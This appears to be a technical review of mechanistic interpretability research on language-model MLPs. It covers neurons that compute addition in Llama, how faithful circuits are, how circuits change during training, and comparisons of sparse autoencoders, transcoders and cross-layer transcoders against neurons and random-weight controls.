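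To find where this happens, the researchers searched the residual stream for small sets of directions that they could swap between prompts with predictable results. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month or the number of months separately, and the answer changed accordingly. Just after this MLP, replacing the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could replace the answer. The MLP therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number of months.

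Swapping activity between tasks confirmed that the model computes an ordinary sum. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activity from a question about months made it complete an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114.

They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions holding the sum. For each neuron's value vector, they measured the fraction of its length that lies within those directions, and kept the 28 of 14,336 neurons that scored above 0.4. A random vector would score about 0.06. Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting the other 14,308 to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the errors added in the second case were on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably leave out some neurons that matter for these sums.

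The neurons represent a sum by its position on several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so 22 is at 72 degrees, the same place as 2 and 12. A circle with a period of 20 separates 12 from 22. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to its own circle.

Circles with short periods help to distinguish neighbouring answers. Consecutive sums are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with a period of 100, but 180 degrees apart on the one with a period of 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons for the period-2 circle, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct sum was even, or the reverse.

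In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use the multiplication in a gated MLP to combine the two numbers, with the gate responding to one number and the other input responding to the other. In questions about the time, for example, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5. Its other input responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron is strongly active only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1.

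The sum's position on each circle appears only when the MLP adds the neurons' value vectors together, so the complete feature is in the MLP output and not in any single neuron. Decomposing that output could reveal the sum, while reading the neurons individually would show only parts of the calculation. These neurons also carry out a procedure that works for many pairs of numbers, rather than storing a separate fact for each pair.

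### How much depends on the task and the test

Agreement and addition suit circuit tracing because researchers can generate hundreds of prompts with the same structure. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked whether neuron circuits stay the same across examples in six tasks and five models. For each example, they listed the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Neurons that appeared on the lists for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each list.

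Removing these few recurring neurons still lowered accuracy on their own task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing the recurring neurons of other tasks did. Li and Subramani found the opposite when they used whole MLP blocks and attention heads as units. The same components recurred across examples, but removing one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. These results add to the doubts about locating facts by disabling whole MLPs.

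In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of SAE latents were only slightly more consistent across examples than circuits of neurons. The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. Of all the neurons that either RelP or a version of integrated gradients selected for a task, both methods selected only about 16%.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed for several known circuits that the scores also depend on how researchers remove units. Mean ablation removes only information that varies between prompts. Every prompt in the agreement test calls for a verb, so an ablated neuron can still add its usual support for verbs. The 200 neurons in Llama therefore account for the choice between "has" and "have", but not for everything the model needs to produce a verb.

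Setting activations to zero also removes the constant part, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs normally. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits under zero ablation. Feucht and colleagues used zero ablation to test their 28 neurons, so unusual activations may have caused part of the drop to 24% accuracy. But unusual activations can't explain why the model stayed 86% accurate with only those neurons active in the layer.

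RelP also holds attention weights fixed, so its scores leave out a neuron's effect on which tokens later heads attend to. The ablation test uses the original model, so it can show that the circuit is incomplete, but not which neurons are missing. Attention still runs when researchers test a circuit of MLP neurons, so the 200 neurons are only the MLPs' part of the mechanism.

### How a circuit changes during training

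During training, a model can keep the same behaviour while the neurons and heads that produce it change. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) tracks subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. After that, the number of neurons needed to control it generally fell, and the main attention heads often changed. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 contributed most at first, but a head in layer 13 later replaced them. Many of the neurons stayed important but switched from the route through the layer 15 heads to the one through the layer 13 head.

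For the fully trained Pythia-1B, the researchers built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, partly by hand. Ten neurons at the subject respond mainly to plurals, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. Mean-ablating the circuit reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 78%. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value. The circuit worked about as well on sentences from Wikipedia, where the figures were 73% and 82%.

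Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP at the subject because removing it disrupted the whole model. They suggest this MLP may create the singular or plural feature, while the circuit only carries it to the verb. If so, the model relies on these 18 neurons for agreement but stores the knowledge of which nouns are plural elsewhere.

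## Testing whether extracted features are the MLP's own

Circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE latents can explain the same behaviour about equally well, so a working circuit doesn't show that its latents are units the MLP uses. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show this either, because many different sums of directions approximate the same vector, and SAE training can produce one whose directions the MLP doesn't use.

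In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic vectors with known features to compare how well SAEs reconstruct vectors with how well they recover the underlying features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE under ideal settings, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

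Their vectors were simpler than real activations because the features occurred independently, but they had more active features per dimension. They had one for every five dimensions, whereas an SAE on Llama's MLP output with 50 active latents has one active latent for every 82. The 7% to 9% result shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, but these differences mean it isn't an estimate for real SAEs.

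### A language model with known features

For *Sparse Transformer*, three of the same researchers trained a language model that has known units but still processes real text. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 ReLU neurons, but the model keeps only the eight most active for each token and sets the rest to zero. The MLP output is therefore an exact sum of eight scaled value vectors, which is the structure an SAE assumes.

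The neurons are also unusually easy to interpret. One fires on planning verbs such as "brainstorm", and another on loud noises. On automatic interpretation, where guessing would score 0.5, the neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for neurons in an equally wide model without the limit of eight.

The researchers then trained a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP and an SAE on the same MLP's output, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. They matched each neuron's value vector to the most similar decoder column and averaged the cosine similarities across neurons.

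| Measure | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true value vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.010 | 0.038 |

Perfect recovery would score 1. A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, because a few of them would lie fairly close to any given value vector by chance. The SAE therefore learned something about the neurons, but the transcoder's score was about twice as far above chance. The averages don't show whether either method found some neurons exactly and missed others, or found most of them roughly.

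The transcoder did better even though its task is harder. The researchers' explanation is that an SAE can use any convenient directions that add up to the right output, while a transcoder must also determine from the input when to use each one.

Interference may also be part of the reason. Even if an SAE's decoder held the true value vectors, its encoder would have to infer from the output which eight neurons had fired. With 8,192 value vectors in 256 dimensions, many overlap, so a one-step encoder misidentifies which neurons fired, as in the earlier example with three directions in a plane. Training may then move the decoder away from the true vectors to compensate. A transcoder can avoid this problem by learning the neurons' own key vectors, which determine exactly which neurons fire.

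The transcoder also scored higher than the SAE with 4 or 16 active latents and with different ways of enforcing sparsity. The SAE's similarity score never rose above 0.469, and the transcoder's was always at least 1.5 times as high. But each transcoder latent had a single encoder vector, just as each neuron in this model has a single key vector. Llama's gated neurons multiply two values computed from the input, which one such latent can't copy exactly, so the transcoder's advantage may be smaller in Llama.

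The other limitation is that the researchers built this model to be sparse. In an ordinary MLP, thousands of neurons contribute to each output, and there may be no definite list of true features to recover. In a second experiment, closer to this situation, the researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Most of each original neuron's activity went to about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron drew mostly on about 150 originals. One new neuron combined body parts after "own" with time expressions after "upon". Superposition theory predicts this kind of mixture. Recovering the original 8,192 neurons from the dense copy would be a harder test for both methods.

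### Transcoders and SAEs in ordinary models

Paulo and colleagues had reported that transcoder latents are easier to interpret than SAE latents. Ye and colleagues found only a small difference on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The transcoder scored 0.790 for automatic interpretation and 0.854 for sparse probing, while an SAE on the MLP output scored 0.782 and 0.846. The transcoder did better on absorption (0.025 against 0.087, where lower is better), so it was less likely to spread one simple concept over several latents.

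The SAE explained 70% of the variance in the output, compared with 64% for the transcoder. In the small sparse model, the transcoder had the lower reconstruction error, probably because it could copy that MLP's computation almost exactly. Given this reversal, transcoders' advantage in recovering features may not be as large in ordinary models.

Neither transcoders nor residual-stream SAEs are consistently more stable when the wording of a text changes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. They measured overlap as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on either. In GPT-2, the average overlap was 0.79 for transcoders and 0.37 for SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.57 for transcoders and 0.78 for SAEs. Some of the changes in active latents may come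 from the language models themselves, since the synonym also changed the predicted next token in 21% of cases.

### Controls with random weights

High interpretability scores are weaker evidence of learned features if SAEs also score well on models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They also ran trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

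Automatic interpretation scores were little better than chance when every token had a new random vector. But in many settings the random models scored about as high as the trained ones, and the gap was smaller in the larger models.

One possible reason SAEs find interpretable latents in random networks is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose the vector for each token is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same few features in new directions. An SAE could find a latent for "Tuesday" in these vectors, and the latent would match a real feature of the text, but the model wouldn't have learned that feature. Heap and colleagues also found signs in simple experiments that random networks can make their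 inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

Latents in the later layers of trained models responded to more kinds of token, while most latents in random models responded to just one or a few. A latent that responds to one idea expressed in many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than a high score. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. Their results are for the residual stream, which contains the original token vectors, so scores for SAEs on MLP outputs could differ.

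Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They used SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 active per token, on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The editing score in the table comes from RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others. The two columns are for JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs.

| Version | Explained variance | Editing score |
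|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.58 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that SAEs with random parts match fully trained ones, and that the usual tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The closest match is the version in the second row, whose decoder isn't very random. Training kept each decoder column at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. That still lets a column learn a great deal, because it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction.

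The two versions with fixed parts did clearly worse, which suggests that learned directions matter for reconstruction and editing. However, explained variance was still surprisingly high with random directions, at 0.58. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, a trained encoder can evidently find a combination that fits moderately well.

On sparse probing, the SAE with a fixed random decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70 with 225 active latents. This is unsurprising, because the test uses only the latents' activations, which come from the trained encoder.

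### Latents that copy neurons

Random controls show how much to trust a score, but they don't show which latents belong to the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski investigated this by comparing the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs those transcoders imitate.

A gated neuron has two input vectors, while a latent has only one, so the comparison needs some algebra. Let g and u be the neuron's readings of the input along its W_gate and W_up vectors. When g is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it, and the activation is approximately

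g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

A neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input points along W_gate plus W_up, and strongly negative when it points along W_gate minus W_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They counted a latent as matching a neuron if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of one of the neuron's units.

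The table gives results for six of the transcoders, averaged over the second half of each model's layers. The last column weights each latent by how often it is active.

| Transcoder | Matching share of the dictionary | Matching share of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 55% |
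| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-fold expansion | 31.1% | 34% |

In seven of the 13 transcoders, latents that match neurons made up more than half of the active latents in later layers. They were generally less common in earlier layers, making up 22% of active latents in the first half of Gemma 3 4B, for example. The share also depends on the threshold. For the Llama transcoder, it was 65% with a threshold of 0.6 at one layer two thirds of the way through the model.

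Ye and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They compared the decoder columns of a Gemma 2 2B transcoder with the MLP's value vectors and found that only 3.2% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a neuron, while 66% were below 0.3. But they counted each latent once, however often it fired. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents matching neurons are on average more than ten times as active as the others. If 10% of latents match neurons and fire ten times as often as the rest, they make up 53% of active latents.

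Ye and colleagues' figure was also lower because their threshold was stricter and they looked for the most positive similarity, which excluded latents that copied the negative side of a neuron. They also studied a middle layer, but matches are most common in later layers. The two studies are therefore compatible. Few latents in a dictionary copy neurons, but those few account for much of what the dictionary does in later layers.

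A latent and a neuron can share a direction but respond to different inputs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared their activations. A neuron's activation usually predicted very well whether its matching latent would fire. But at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the latents fired only about a third as often as their matching neurons, so a latent can be a more selective version of a neuron.

### Whether the other latents reflect the computation

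A latent that doesn't match any neuron may still represent a feature of the MLP, because the MLP may spread that feature over many neurons. Ye and colleagues found that 28% of the unmatched transcoder latents they sampled represented a broader concept, compared with 32% of the matched ones, so a latent's readability doesn't indicate whether it matches a neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead compared the *Jacobians* of the MLP and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Two networks can produce the same outputs on ordinary text but have different Jacobians. Suppose an MLP has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, and it copies the first. A transcoder that copies the second would reconstruct every output in that data perfectly. But its Jacobian would be (0, 1) while the MLP's is (1, 0), so their cosine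 similarity would be zero.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It stayed at about 0.3 with only the latents that matched neurons, and fell to about 0.05 with only the unmatched latents. Most other layers showed a similar pattern. The unmatched latents therefore help reconstruct the output but contribute little to matching the MLP's response to small changes in its input.

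But this test tends to favour neurons. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron also copies one of those terms. The test also covers only tiny changes to the input, while a feature such as "France" may matter mainly for distinguishing inputs that are far apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they didn't test larger interventions in this way. Even the full transcoder's similarity of 0.3 is low, and in later layers the same number of the most active neurons did as well or better without any training.

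### Training the same dictionary twice

If latents correspond to something in the MLP, training again from different random weights should produce many of the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as reproduced if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's.

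| Latents in each transcoder | Reproduced | Matching a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 to 1 million latents added only 1,600 reproducible ones. At the largest size, about 98% of latents had no close counterpart in the other run. The other 2% or so were active more often, but still made up only 14% of active latents.

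The starting weights explain some of this. In the TopK transcoders, many unmatched latents stayed close to their random initial directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. Latents that matched neurons had usually turned completely away from their initial directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at neuron directions instead, the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Since dictionaries with such different encoders can reconstruct the output equally well, reconstruction error can't show which one better describes the MLP.

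The result was different for JumpReLU transcoders. Of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 were reproducible but only 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least four fifths of the reproducible latents were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these latents, which count against their broader claim that only latents matching neurons correspond reliably to something in the MLP. Some could be genuine features spread over several neurons, but latents could also be reproducible because two training runs share the same bias.

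Most of their work concerns transcoders, but an appendix reports a similar experiment with SAEs on the MLP output. They trained two TopK SAEs with 262,144 latents on the same layer. An SAE's encoder and decoder both operate in the output space, so they compared both with the neurons' value vectors, this time with a threshold of 0.5. About 4.4% of the latents matched a neuron, and these made up 19% of active latents.

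These matches are good evidence that the SAE found some of the MLP's own directions. It never received the neurons' activations, and a random direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions would almost never have a similarity of 0.5 with a given value vector. Of the matching latents, 83% reappeared in the second SAE, compared with 1.2% of the others.

Overall, though, only 4.8% of the SAE's latents were reproducible, compared with about 8% for a transcoder of the same size on the same layer. These figures are preliminary because the experiment covers only one layer and one type of SAE, and the paper even lists the lack of a study of SAEs on MLP outputs among its limitations. According to the same list, such SAEs may be a more promising basis for circuit tracing because they learn fewer copies of neurons.

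### Reconstructing the output or preserving predictions

A dictionary can reproduce the MLP's output more accurately without preserving the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with MLPs that kept only their most active neurons. They measured FVU and *KL divergence*, which here is how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's when the sparse replacements are used. Lower is better for both.

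Keeping only the most active neurons gave poor results at first. In Gemma 3 4B, FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct each sparse MLP's output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although their FVU was still higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

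The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence but gave the public transcoders no such correction. The results from the neurons alone support their conclusion better. Adding a direct path from the MLP's input, and then a further adjustment for each neuron, lowered FVU but not KL divergence.

A related measure, *replacement score*, estimates how much of a circuit's influence passes through the chosen units instead of through reconstruction errors. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

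### Features that neurons miss

The best evidence for learned latents comes from a test on word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked for units in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that distinguished each pair from either word alone. The text that most strongly activated the best unit contained the pair in 75.6% of cases when the units were transcoder latents, and in almost none when they were neurons.

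This advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained with a nested objective, which requires smaller portions of the dictionary to work by themselves, but only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder. On a set of 113 broader tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages, neurons did better. The best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B beat the best transcoder latent on 70 tasks, lost on 18, and tied on 25.

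Word pairs are especially relevant to factual recall, because early MLPs seem to combine the parts of a name before later layers use the result. Copies of neurons are also less common in early layers. A transcoder may therefore work better for finding a representation of "Michael Jordan" in those layers, although detecting the pair doesn't prove that the model uses the same representation.

Some latents combine neurons in an understandable way. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents that responded only to "red". One of these latents had a decoder with a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the first neuron alone and 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons. This is only one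 example, but it shows how a transcoder could separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons.

The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3.1 8B gives a less clear result. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the directions that hold the sum, 63 of them closely aligned with the 28 addition neurons Feucht and colleagues had found. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%, while removing only the 63 lowered it to 75%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. But the difference between 75% and 31% suggests that they matter when the 63 are missing.

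### Cross-layer transcoders

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs, so it can represent a feature spread over those layers. But the transcoder can also reproduce the MLPs' outputs without reproducing the steps that led to them. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 detects that a text is about France, and the MLP in layer 10 uses this to write "Paris". A cross-layer latent at layer 5 could write "Paris" directly into the reconstructed output of layer 10. The prediction would be correct, but the circuit would leave out the computation in layer 10. Georg Lange and colleagues argued in 2026 that the training of these transcoders favors unfaithful circuits.

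Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this in two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they calculated what share of its decoder's squared length went to later layers. The share was generally more than 80% for latents that didn't resemble a neuron, and about half for a distinct group of neuron-like latents in later layers. The correlation between resembling a neuron and writing to later layers ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across models and layers.

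They suggest that the connections to later layers don't reflect the original model's computation. But the same correlation could appear if these transcoders worked as intended, because a latent for a feature shared by several MLPs shouldn't resemble a single neuron in one of them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could change an earlier MLP's output in the original model and check whether the later MLPs respond as the cross-layer latent predicts.
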